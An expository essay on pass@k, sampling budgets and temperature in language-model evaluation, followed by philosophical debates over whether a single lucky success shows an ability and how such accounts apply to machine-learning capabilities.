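# Pass@k and sampling budgets as definitions of what a model can do

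## What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of a language model's k answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers need such a measure because a language model can give a different answer each time it runs. A model may respond to the same request with 999 broken programs and one that works, and it is not obvious whether such a model can write the program. AI developers sometimes defend releasing a model by saying it cannot do some dangerous thing, and nobody can assess that claim without knowing how many tries the model got.

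### How a model produces a sample

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude users puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. One complete output is called a sample. Two samples for the same prompt may match for a hundred tokens and then diverge, after which each continues from a different text. In a program or a proof, one early token may determine whether the rest can work.

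A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, according to the programming tutorial site Real Python. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first token has an 88% chance of being drawn. Its chance rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. Many evaluations also exclude the least probable tokens. With a "top-p" of 0.95, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

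Repeated runs of a prompt at temperature zero often produce different texts, even though the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The responses differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That changes the rounding errors, which can change which of two closely scored tokens comes out on top. When the company made the order of addition independent of batch size,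 all 1,000 texts were identical.

Users cannot turn down the randomness of some current models. Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to omit temperature and related settings. According to Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

### From one sample to k samples

For a given model, prompt and settings, a problem's success probability, p, is the chance that a single sample solves it. A verifier checks whether a sample is correct. It may be a set of unit tests (short checks that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones), a proof checker, an answer key, another trained model or a person. Pass@1 is the average of p over all the problems in a benchmark. For pass@k, the model gets a sampling budget of k samples per problem, and a problem counts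 as solved if at least one of them is correct.

The formula for a single problem takes only a few lines. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a problem with p = 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@10 is about 1%, pass@100 is about 9.5% and pass@1000 is about 63%. More than a third of runs of a thousand samples therefore contain no correct answer, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one correct sample takes 2,995 samples, and a 99% chance takes 4,603. When p is small, pass@k depends almost entirely on the product of k and p. A product of 1 gives about 63% and a product of 3 gives about 95%, so a problem with p = 0.00001 has nearly the same pass@k at budgets a hundred times larger.

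The derivation assumes that each attempt is an independent draw and that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so the thousandth sample is exactly as likely to succeed as the first. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions explicitly. These assumptions rule out a model that reads the error message from its last attempt and repairs the code. They also make k samples a poor analogue of a person trying k times, since people remember what went wrong.

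The value of p also depends on both the model and the sampling settings. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented OpenAI's coding model Codex, reports that one version of the model did best at pass@1 with a temperature of 0.2 and best at pass@100 with a temperature of 0.8. With one try, the model should give its most probable answer, which a low temperature favors. Over a hundred tries, a higher temperature helps by producing varied answers rather than near-copies of the same wrong one. A pass@1 and a pass@100 that are each measured at their own best temperature therefore describe different sets of success probabilities, even when they appear in the same row of a table.

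Pass@k also leaves out the step of finding a correct sample among the k, which matters to anyone who wants to use the answer. Best-of-n includes this step by drawing n samples and submitting the one that a verifier ranks highest. It succeeds as often as pass@k with k = n if the verifier always recognises a correct sample, and less often if the verifier sometimes ranks a wrong sample above a correct one. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance choose among the k samples.

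### What an average over problems hides

A benchmark score is an average, so very different models can have the same score. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A has p = 0.5 on every problem, while model B has p = 1 on half of the problems and p = 0 on the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, model A scores 99.9%, but model B still scores 50%, and would at any k, because it solves half of the problems on the first try and never solves the rest.

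The same pair shows why the order of the calculation matters. Putting B's pass@1 of 50% into the formula as p = 0.5 gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, twice the true figure. The formula applies to a single problem, so pass@k has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged.

Real benchmarks are a mixture. Chen and colleagues print three programming problems with Codex's success probability on each, and the formula then gives the chances at larger budgets:

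| Problem | One sample (p) | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Unscramble a text whose letters rotate in groups of three | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The average rises smoothly, but a different problem accounts for most of the increase at each stage. The first problem contributes nearly all of its gain before k reaches 10. Between 10 and 100, the second levels off, and most of the gain comes from the third, which the model gets right once in 200 samples. In general, pass@k is roughly a count of the problems whose p is well above 1/k, so raising k includes problems that the model solves less often.

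Dragoi and colleagues point out that if a model has any chance above zero of solving a problem in one sample, pass@k tends to 100% as k grows. They therefore distrust large sampling budgets on problems with short numerical answers, where a model can guess the right number. On one set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers, an open model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 samples.

### From program synthesis to a limit on ability

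The measure came from program synthesis, the field that builds software to write programs from descriptions of what they should do. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode (a line-by-line description of a program in plain English) into C++ code. They scored it by "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within B trials. Each trial compiled one candidate program and ran it on public tests, and the final program also had to pass hidden tests. The success rate rose from about a quarter when the system submitted only its top translation to 44.7% with 100 trials.

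The system kept a ranked list of 100 candidate translations for each line and tried combinations in order of probability, rather than sampling at random. This list limited what it could solve. Kulal and colleagues calculated that, on problems new to the system, even an infinite budget would have given a success rate of at most 55.2%, because each remaining program had at least one line with no correct translation on the list. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary has no such list to exhaust, because every finite text has some probability, though often a tiny one, unless a setting like top-p excludes it.

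Chen and colleagues adopted the idea, applied it to random samples and made pass@k the standard score for coding models. Their benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They drew 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k from the number that passed. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 28.81% at k = 1, 46.81% at k = 10 and 72.31% at k = 100, though the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for 100 samples. A version one-fortieth the size scored 36.27% at k = 100, higher than the largest model's score at k = 1. These 2021 scores are now only of historical interest, but later work kept the format. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists dozens of later models under the same three budgets. One of them, Meta's LLaMA-65B, scored lower than the largest Codex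 at k = 1, with 23.7%, but higher at k = 100, with 79.3%. Which of two models is better can therefore depend on k, although these two scores come from different teams and may not be strictly comparable.

In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues offered pass@k, which combines repeated sampling with unit tests, as an approximation of how programmers try something, run it, and try again when it breaks. They also considered a user without tests, typing in an editor that suggests a single completion. A version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to choose among them, and 44.5% when the choice was the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. The samples included a correct program for most of the problems, but a user without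 the tests would often have received an incorrect one.

Later researchers also used pass@k to study how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model. In RLVR, the model produces samples, an automatic verifier marks the correct ones, and training makes similar outputs more probable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models, meaning models before RLVR, with their trained versions by pass@k at large k. They said explicitly that they were measuring the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity, not its practical usefulness. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) also treats consistent failure despite a vast sampling budget as a sign that a problem lies beyond the model's reasoning boundary.

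That boundary depends on k, which researchers choose. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a correct solution, and regard 128 or 1,024 samples as realistic. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses k values up to 32, because larger budgets give flawed reasoning more chances to succeed by luck. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8, partly to save computation, and still presents the result as a measure of reasoning capability. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 0.8% chance of counting as solved at k = 8, 3% at k = 32 and 64% at k = 1,024.

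Suppose a model solves some programming problem with probability p = 0.001 per sample. A programmer who has good tests and draws a thousand samples has a 63% chance of finding a working program. Someone using the same model who has no tests and takes the first output will get a broken program 999 times in 1,000. Is the model able to write the program, unable to write it, or able only together with something that checks its output?

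## Philosophical arguments about whether one success shows an ability

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who does something once, by luck, was able to do it. Some accept the success inference, the principle that someone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. Others hold the control view, that being able to do something requires control over it, so a fluke does not show ability. Each idea sounds right by itself, but they cannot both be true, because people sometimes succeed at things they do not control.

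### Kenny's darts and cards, and Austin's putt

In the 1970s the British philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. Kenny concluded that the player does not have the ability to hit the bull. In another example, Kenny picks a card from a pack without seeing the faces. He can pick a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other, but he cannot pick a card of a particular color on request.

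Kenny was arguing against the idea that ability is a kind of possibility. Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, writes ◇A for "it is possible that A". If ability were a kind of possibility, "she is able to do A" would have to obey the same rules as ◇A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), Kenny's examples are counterexamples to two separate rules:

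- The darts player is a counterexample to A → ◇A, the rule that whatever happens is possible. Logicians call it T.
- The cards are a counterexample to ◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B), the rule that if it is possible for one of two things to happen, then at least one of them is possible.

Both rules hold for possibility. Logicians call A possible if A is true in at least one possible world, which is a complete way things might have gone. The actual world is one of these, so whatever happens is possible. The rule about "or" holds because any world in which Kenny draws a red or black card is either a world in which he draws a red one or a world in which he draws a black one.

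Someone who thinks that ability is a kind of possibility can answer the darts example by choosing a weaker logic that lacks T. The card example is harder to answer, because even the weakest standard modal logic contains the rule about "or". Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, strengthens this objection with Kenny's dartboard. A person who can hit the board can hit one square millimeter of it or another, but there may be no particular square millimeter that she can hit.

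The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave the opposite kind of case in 1956. A good golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he thinks he could have holed it. If he is right, one failure does not prove inability. This is consistent with modal logic, which does not allow the step from "it did not happen" to "it was not possible". Austin did think that one success proves ability. In a passage that Jaster quotes, he wrote that if a golfer holes a putt, it follows "according to ordinary English" that he has the ability to do it.

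### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish the general ability to do something from the specific ability to do it on a particular occasion. A tennis player who has learned to serve and has done it many times keeps the general ability even when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. She also has the specific ability when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball.

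Everyone in this debate agrees that one hit does not show a general ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, calls this obvious and defends the success inference only for specific abilities. A lucky darts player may have been able to hit the bull at 3 pm today without being able to hit bulls in general. A champion who is drunk at 3 pm may be able to hit bulls in general but not at that moment. Mandelkern suspects that Kenny confused the two kinds of ability, because the darts player's failure to repeat the hit is a fact about his general ability.

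Another of Kenny's examples is harder to dismiss. He can never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses, and is right half of the time. According to Kenny, each time he guesses right, he spells the word correctly although he cannot spell it correctly. This claim is about particular occasions, so it directly contradicts the success inference.

According to Jaster, specificity comes in degrees. When people say what someone can do, they hold some facts about the person and the surroundings fixed and let others vary. Fred has trained in handstands and has a broken arm. He can do a handstand if speakers hold only his training and sense of balance fixed, but not if they also hold the broken arm fixed. If they hold every fact of the occasion fixed, only the actual occasion counts. In this extreme sense, anyone who tried and succeeded was able to, and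 anyone who tried and failed, including Austin's golfer, was not. As speakers hold fewer facts fixed, a single success or failure proves less about what the person can do.

Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. She did not have the intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute how much control is required. If ordinary language has both senses, those who infer ability from one success and those who require control may both be right, the first about simple ability and the second about intentional ability.

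### What the main theories require

The philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the idea that ability is a kind of possibility into what is now the existential analysis:

S is able to do A if and only if S does A in at least one accessible possible world.

A world is accessible if it matches the actual one in the facts about S and S's circumstances that matter in the conversation. A healthy swallow is able to fly, but a penguin is not, because its build rules out flight in every accessible world. If a woman's bike is gone, it is still true to say that she can ride a bike when the conversation is about her skills, but not when it is about how she will get home tonight. The actual world matches itself, so whatever a person actually does, she does in at least one accessible world, and the success inference follows.

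The existential analysis has trouble with Kenny's cards, and it also requires very little for an ability. A clumsy five-year-old hits the bullseye in some accessible world, so the analysis implies that she is definitely able to hit it on her next throw, which few people would say.

David Hume and G. E. Moore thought of ability in terms of what a person would do, which leads to the conditional analysis:

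S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

This explains people's reluctance about the five-year-old, since nobody can say that she would hit the bull if she tried. But there are counterexamples in both directions. Austin's golfer tried to hole a putt and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, yet he seems to have been able to. A defender can reply that he lacked only the specific ability on that occasion.

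In the other direction, Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red candies. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses a coma patient who would raise her arm if she tried, because she would have to be awake to try.

A person may also be able to do something even if she would fail when she tried to do it. Mandelkern describes a passenger in an elevator where the wires for the second- and third-floor buttons are crossed. If she tries to go to the second floor, she ends up on the third. She can still get to the second floor, because she would arrive there if she tried to go to the third. In 2017 Mandelkern and two co-authors therefore proposed that S is able to do A if and only if there is some available action such that, if S tried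 to do that action, S would do A.

Jaster replaces the conditional with a proportion, in what she calls the success view:

An agent is able to perform an action if and only if it performs that action in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do so.

Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. She distinguishes it from a track record, the share of a person's actual attempts that succeeded, which is only evidence of the rate. The coma patient is no longer a problem, because there are no relevant situations in which the patient intends to raise her arm, and so no sufficient proportion in which she succeeds. What proportion is sufficient depends on the context. Jaster also gives more weight to better performances, so a flawless piano performance counts for more than a clumsy one.

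Kenny's verdicts follow from this definition. A single hit in the actual world does not make the proportion high. Someone who intends to draw a red or black card practically always does so, while someone who intends to draw a red card succeeds half the time, so any threshold between 50% and 100% separates the two cases.

Views that require a minimum success rate have difficulty with feats that even the best performers rarely achieve. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 meters in record time, although he almost always fails when he tries. They also cite Kenny himself, who allowed that one performance may be enough to show an ability for a feat such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. Jaster can reply that the required success rate is lower in such contexts. But people don't credit a beginner at darts with an ability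 when his success rate is the same as Bolt's at record time, so they must be responding to something besides the rate.

In Kenny's tightrope example, a single crossing of Niagara is excellent evidence of skill, because people almost never get across by luck. A single bullseye in darts is weaker evidence, since even a player with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each throw will probably hit at least one in a thousand throws. How strongly one success supports a general ability therefore depends on how easily it could have happened without that ability. Under the success inference, which is a bolder claim, any success guarantees the specific ability, however lucky it was.

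### Mandelkern's argument from chances

The debate over Kenny's cases had stalled because each side disputed the other's intuitions about them. Mandelkern looked for new evidence in people's judgments about how likely it is that someone is able to do something. His main example is Susie, a haphazard player who barely hits the dartboard and gets a bullseye about once in a thousand throws, by luck. She will throw a dart at 3 pm, and Mandelkern asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit a bullseye then.

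Mandelkern answers 0.1%, and he reports that the people he informally polled agree. He answers in the same way for a pianist with a 20% chance of playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without an error, and for Ginger, a basketball player who makes 10% of her free throws.

People who answer 0.1% may be giving the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye rather than the chance that she can. To separate the two, Mandelkern supposes that she has only a 50% chance of throwing. The chance that she will hit a bullseye drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit one still seems to be 0.1%. Similarly, if the coach has a 20% chance of sending Ginger on to take the shot, the chance that she will make it is 2%, but the chance that she can make it remains 10%. Mandelkern got the same answers about a past game from speakers of Hindi and French, languages whose past tenses separate "was able to"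 from "did" more clearly than English does.

It is certain that Susie has no real control over whether she hits the bullseye. If ability required control, as the control view holds, it would be equally certain that she is not able to hit it, and the probability that she is able to would be 0%. But that probability seems to be 0.1%, and "Susie might be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm" seems true. The argument against the control view still applies if Susie is less skilled, because however small her chance of hitting the bullseye when she tries, the chance that she is able to hit it seems at least as large.

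The same judgments support the success inference through a law of probability. If one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. So if trying and succeeding entails being able, Susie must be at least as likely to be able to hit the bullseye as she is to try and hit it. Mandelkern finds this pattern in all his examples. Susie has a 0.1% chance of being able and a 0.05% chance of trying and succeeding, while Ginger's chances are 10% and 2%. The pattern does not prove the entailment, since one claim can be more probable than another without following from it, but Mandelkern offers the success inference as the best explanation of why the pattern never fails.

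Mandelkern can then explain Kenny's card example without the control view. Suppose that Alice is about to draw a card. "Alice can draw a red card" and "Alice can draw a black card" each seem to have a 50% chance of being true. Kenny took both to be false, but on Mandelkern's account nobody should assert either one because nobody knows which is true. He treats "seize" in the same way: there is at least a 50% chance that Kenny can spell it correctly this time.

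Mandelkern also uses the judgments to choose between theories that accept the success inference. On the existential analysis, Susie is certainly able to hit the bullseye, so the chance should be close to 100%. A conditional analysis does better, because in his examples

Pr(S is able to do A) = Pr(S does A, given that S tries to do A).

Mandelkern holds that this equation is right by default but has exceptions, including the elevator with the crossed wires. The equation also depends on how one understands "if". On some theories, "if Susie tries, she will hit the bullseye" means that trying would guarantee a hit. The conditional would then have no chance of being true, so Mandelkern needs a theory on which it can be 0.1% likely.

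In the version with available actions, the answer depends on how actions are divided. Jim faces ten buttons and does not know which one turns on the autopilot. The chance that he can turn it on now is 10% if the action is pressing some button, and 100% if each button counts as a separate action, since one of them certainly works. People can interpret the question either way. But if the actions are pressing one button of a given pair, the chance is 50%, and nobody interprets the question that way. Mandelkern calls this a real challenge and suspects that people divide actions only as coarsely or as finely as possible.

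The 0.1% is the probability that Susie is able, without qualification, to hit the bullseye on this throw, not a measure of how much ability she has. On the simple conditional analysis, a lucky hit is enough for ability, so she is able to hit it on the one throw in a thousand that hits and unable to on the other 999. The same reasoning implies that Austin's golfer was unable to hole the putt he missed, which is a problem for the analysis if he was just unlucky. Mandelkern can add that the golfer kept his general ability, but the golfer was annoyed about that particular putt.

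Mandelkern's evidence consists of his own intuitions, his informal polling and a few informants, and a controlled survey might find something different. His test with the 50% chance of a throw doesn't rule out that people answer with Susie's success rate when she tries, without judging whether she is able to hit the bullseye. That rate stays at 0.1% however likely she is to throw, and a defender of the control view could say that it is relevant to ability but too low to count as ability.

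That reply must also account for judgments that involve no numbers. It seems true that Susie might be able to hit a bullseye. Mandelkern finds no natural reading of the claim that there is no chance at all that she is able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm, but she might hit one. If "able" had an ordinary sense that required control, like Mele's intentional ability, the claim should sound natural in that sense.

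### Boylan's intermediate position

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan rejects the inference from success to ability but accepts nearly everything that makes it attractive. After a terrible darts player hits the bullseye, he can argue, "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it", and his listeners have to concede the point. Before the throw, it is absurd for him to say, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." Boylan concludes that past success shows past ability, and that "can't" implies "won't".

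Boylan's counterexample to the success inference is a darts player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top half when he aims for the bottom. According to the success inference, if he will hit the top then he can hit the top, and likewise for the bottom. Since he will hit one half or the other, there is a half that he can hit on this throw. Yet before the throw, it does not seem true that he can hit the top, or that he can hit the bottom. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. By the same argument, there is a particular region that the player can hit on this throw, which would be an implausible claim for him to make.

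"If she can't, she won't" is the contrapositive of the success inference, so in ordinary two-valued logic anyone who accepts it must also accept the success inference. Boylan therefore allows a claim to be indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. On his account, "S can do A" is true if some action available to S settles that S does A, false if every available action settles that S does not, and indeterminate otherwise.

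He illustrates this with three players who each say, "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Alice has mastered a shot that always works, so her claim is true. Carol misses the whole board whatever she does, so her claim is false. Billy has some shots that will certainly miss the bullseye and others that may or may not hit it, so his claim is indeterminate.

Suppose that Billy is going to hit the bullseye. "He will hit it" is then true, but "he can hit it" is indeterminate, so the success inference from the first to the second fails. The inference looks so convincing because it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. The inference from "he can't" to "he won't" is safe, because "he can't" is true only if every option rules out a hit. Once the dart has hit the bullseye, the hit is a settled fact about the past, and "he was able to hit it" is true.

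Boylan compares this to Aristotle's puzzle about tomorrow's sea battle. If a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight, a prediction of battle seems neither true nor false today. If the battle takes place, people will look back and call the prediction true.

Mandelkern counts Boylan among those who treat control as a presupposition of ability claims, something a speaker takes for granted in making them. He objects that questions about chances sound wrong when a presupposition is false. For example, if Liam has never missed a rent payment, it makes no sense to ask how likely he is to miss another, and anyone forced to answer would say there is no chance. The question about Susie, however, makes sense, and the answer is not zero.

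This objection applies to only one version of the view, since Boylan offers a presupposition as one of three ways to understand the indeterminacy. People also give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, even if they think nothing yet settles how it will land. They could likewise give an indeterminate ability claim a 0.1% chance.

### Throwers at 0.1%, 10% and 90%

Like Jaster, Malte Willer builds a threshold into the meaning of "able". In a passage quoted by Mandelkern, a person who is able to do something has "a good chance at succeeding in performing the relevant action" if they try. Boylan notes that Willer accepts the inference from "can't" to "won't" but not the one from past success to past ability, so a hopeless darts player who hit the bullseye yesterday was not necessarily able to do so.

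The accounts differ most clearly when applied to three players who hit the bull on 0.1%, 10% and 90% of their throws. The table's middle columns cover the claim "she can hit the bull on this throw", made before the throw. The last column covers the claim "she was able to hit it", made about the weakest player after a lucky hit.

| Account | 0.1% | 10% | 90% | After a hit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
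| Existential (Lewis, Kratzer) | True | True | True | True |
| Conditional (Mandelkern) | 0.1% likely to be true | 10% likely to be true | 90% likely to be true | True |
| Threshold (Jaster, Willer) | Not true in most contexts | Depends on the threshold | True in most contexts | Not true, except in Jaster's most specific sense |
| Indeterminacy (Boylan) | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | True |

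The existential analysis does not distinguish the three players. Boylan's account does not either, at least at first sight, and his verdict on the best player seems too strict. He answers a similar worry by arguing that a man who tells his partner "I can pick you up from work" speaks truly even though cars sometimes break down, because people set breakdowns aside in ordinary conversation. They might set aside an expert's occasional miss in the same way, which would make "she can hit it" true of the player at 90%. Nobody could do this for the player at 0.1%, because it would mean setting aside 999 throws in every thousand.

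On a threshold account, whether a 10% success rate shows an ability depends on what the claim is for. A coach who needs one free throw would hardly rely on Ginger, but a runner who equals a world record in one race out of ten is plainly able to do it. For Jaster and Willer, anyone who knows Ginger's success rate and the threshold knows whether she is able to make the shot. Mandelkern needs no threshold, but on his account someone who knows her success rate may still not know whether this is one of the shots she can make.

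There is little disagreement about general ability. A player who succeeds 90% of the time has it, and a player who succeeds 0.1% of the time does not, even after a single lucky hit.

All of these verdicts concern a single throw. Hitting the bull at least once in a long series of throws is a different action, with its own chance of success. If Susie throws 5,000 darts, she will almost certainly hit the bull at least once, so on a threshold account she is able to do that, even though she is not able to hit it on any particular throw. Kenny's card example has the same structure, since he is able to draw a card that is red or black but is not able to draw a red one and is not able to draw a black one.

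## What it means to say that a language model is able to do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a 2024 paper by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, adapts the conditional analysis of human ability to machine learning. On their account, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They define trying by how the model's outputs respond to changes in the prompt, without assuming that the model has intentions. The account covers general abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers, rather than what a model can do on one particular run.

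### Queries, conditions and success

To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, an evaluator needs queries and a success condition. Each query is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum. A prompting strategy turns the pair into text the model can process, such as "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its parameters and architecture alone, so the prompt is a background condition, as are the temperature, the rule for drawing tokens and any instructions the developer puts before the user's message.

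On one account, most practitioners consider a model able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it does it reliably across queries. The definition allows any conditions because a bad prompt can hide an ability, just as poor light can stop an expert from recognising a forged vase. But a model can also meet this definition without having the ability. If the prompting strategy puts the correct sum in every prompt, any model that can copy text will seem able to add. A model that has memorised the test will also seem able to add.

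The conditional analysis excludes these cases by counting only outputs that are attempts at the task:

A model is able to do A if and only if there are background conditions under which, across queries, it reliably does A whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at A.

A task as narrow as writing one particular program has only one query, so reliability has to mean success across repeated samples and rewordings of the prompt.

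### Trying without intentions

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioral test for whether an output is an attempt at a task. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57" gets 23 + 34 right but fails the test, because it still answers 57 when the numbers change. An attempt can be wrong, so a model whose answers are always one too low still passes the test.

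The evaluator discards every output that is not an attempt and measures how often the remaining ones succeed. This can distinguish models that pass@k cannot. Suppose two models each produce a working program once in 1,000 samples. In the remaining 999 samples, the first model refuses and the second writes broken programs. Their pass@k is identical at every budget, but the first model succeeded on its only attempt and the second on one attempt in 1,000. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a handful of attempts, so an evaluator would need perhaps a million samples from the refusing model, or a prompt that it does not refuse. If the refusing model kept succeeding, it would have the capability, and the other model would not.

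Harding and Sharadin describe the effect of safety training in the same way. On their account, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between outputs, makes harmful attempts rarer but mostly leaves their success rate unchanged. A model that never made the attempt under any conditions would be a harder case, like the man who cannot bring himself to take a red candy. As a possible repair, they suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that carry it out. The refusals would then count, because under the original prompt the probability that the model writes the program is only 0.1%.

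The behavioral test is hard to apply when outputs are sampled randomly. At ordinary temperatures a model may write a different program each time it gets the same prompt, so hardly any output "stays the same". A natural fix is to compare probabilities and check that a given solution becomes much less likely when the problem changes but remains about as likely when only the wording does. Harding and Sharadin offer their test as just one way to make "trying" precise, and accept that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

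### UNIFORM and the size of the gap

Harding and Sharadin argue that being able to do something takes more than a non-zero chance of doing it. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and draws each token at random, with the same probability for every token in the vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a language model can write, so if a non-zero chance were enough, it would be able to prove theorems and translate poetry. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few ability claims are true of it.

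They do not calculate UNIFORM's chances, but the calculation is short. Assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one particular solution that is 100 tokens long. UNIFORM draws each correct token with probability 10^-5, so it writes the whole solution with probability

(10^-5)^100 = 10^-500.

A model that writes the same solution with probability 0.001 is 10^497 times more likely to write it than UNIFORM is. A computer that had drawn a billion samples from UNIFORM every second since the Big Bang would have drawn fewer than 10^27. Even if 10^100 different programs of that length were correct, UNIFORM's chance of writing one of them would be only 10^-400.

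A model that rarely solves a problem can still give a high probability to most tokens of a correct solution. To write one particular 100-token solution once in 1,000 samples, it has to give each token a probability of about 93% on average, since 0.933^100 is about 0.001. A model that chose uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give each token a probability of 0.001%.

Much of this gap exists because any model trained on code will put brackets and colons in sensible places, whatever the problem is. A stricter baseline is the chance that the same model writes the same solution when the prompt asks for a different program. If that chance were one in a billion, and the model's success rate on the real request were one in 1,000, the content of the request would account for a factor of a million. If both were one in 1,000, the success would be a coincidence, however far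 above UNIFORM it was. The gap also shrinks for short answers, because someone who knows only that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 can guess it with p = 0.001.

Whether a large gap is enough for an ability depends on how one defines ability. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A disposition comes in degrees, and it requires that properties of the system and its situation together cause the behavior. On this view, a model with p = 0.001 has a weak capability rather than none, if its success depends on the content of the request. On Harding and Sharadin's view, such a gap would show that the success is not a coincidence, but the model would still be unreliable.

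### How reliable a model has to be

Harding and Sharadin set no minimum success rate, and machine learning researchers who need one have chosen very different numbers. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, say that a model has a capability if a correct answer lies within the distribution of its outputs. Since every output has some probability, they add a cut-off, typically between 0.01 and 0.001. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a model as incapable if its success probability is below about 0.023 and capable if it is at least 0.125, with a transitional zone between. They base these numbers on sampling budgets. At a success probability of 0.125, eight samples contain one correct answer on average, and 0.023 is roughly the highest success probability still plausible after 128 straight failures. A model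 with a success probability of 0.001 is incapable according to Wang and colleagues, and at best borderline according to Kim and colleagues.

The cut-off chosen for the probability of success can determine whether training counts as creating a new capability. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability 0.3, so it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If RLVR raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the problem rises to 0.168, which Wang and colleagues count as a new capability. With a cut-off of 0.001, the model already had the capability before RLVR. Wang and colleagues also say that the model before RLVR would show no successes in 128 samples, but the pass@k formula gives it a 27% chance of at least one.

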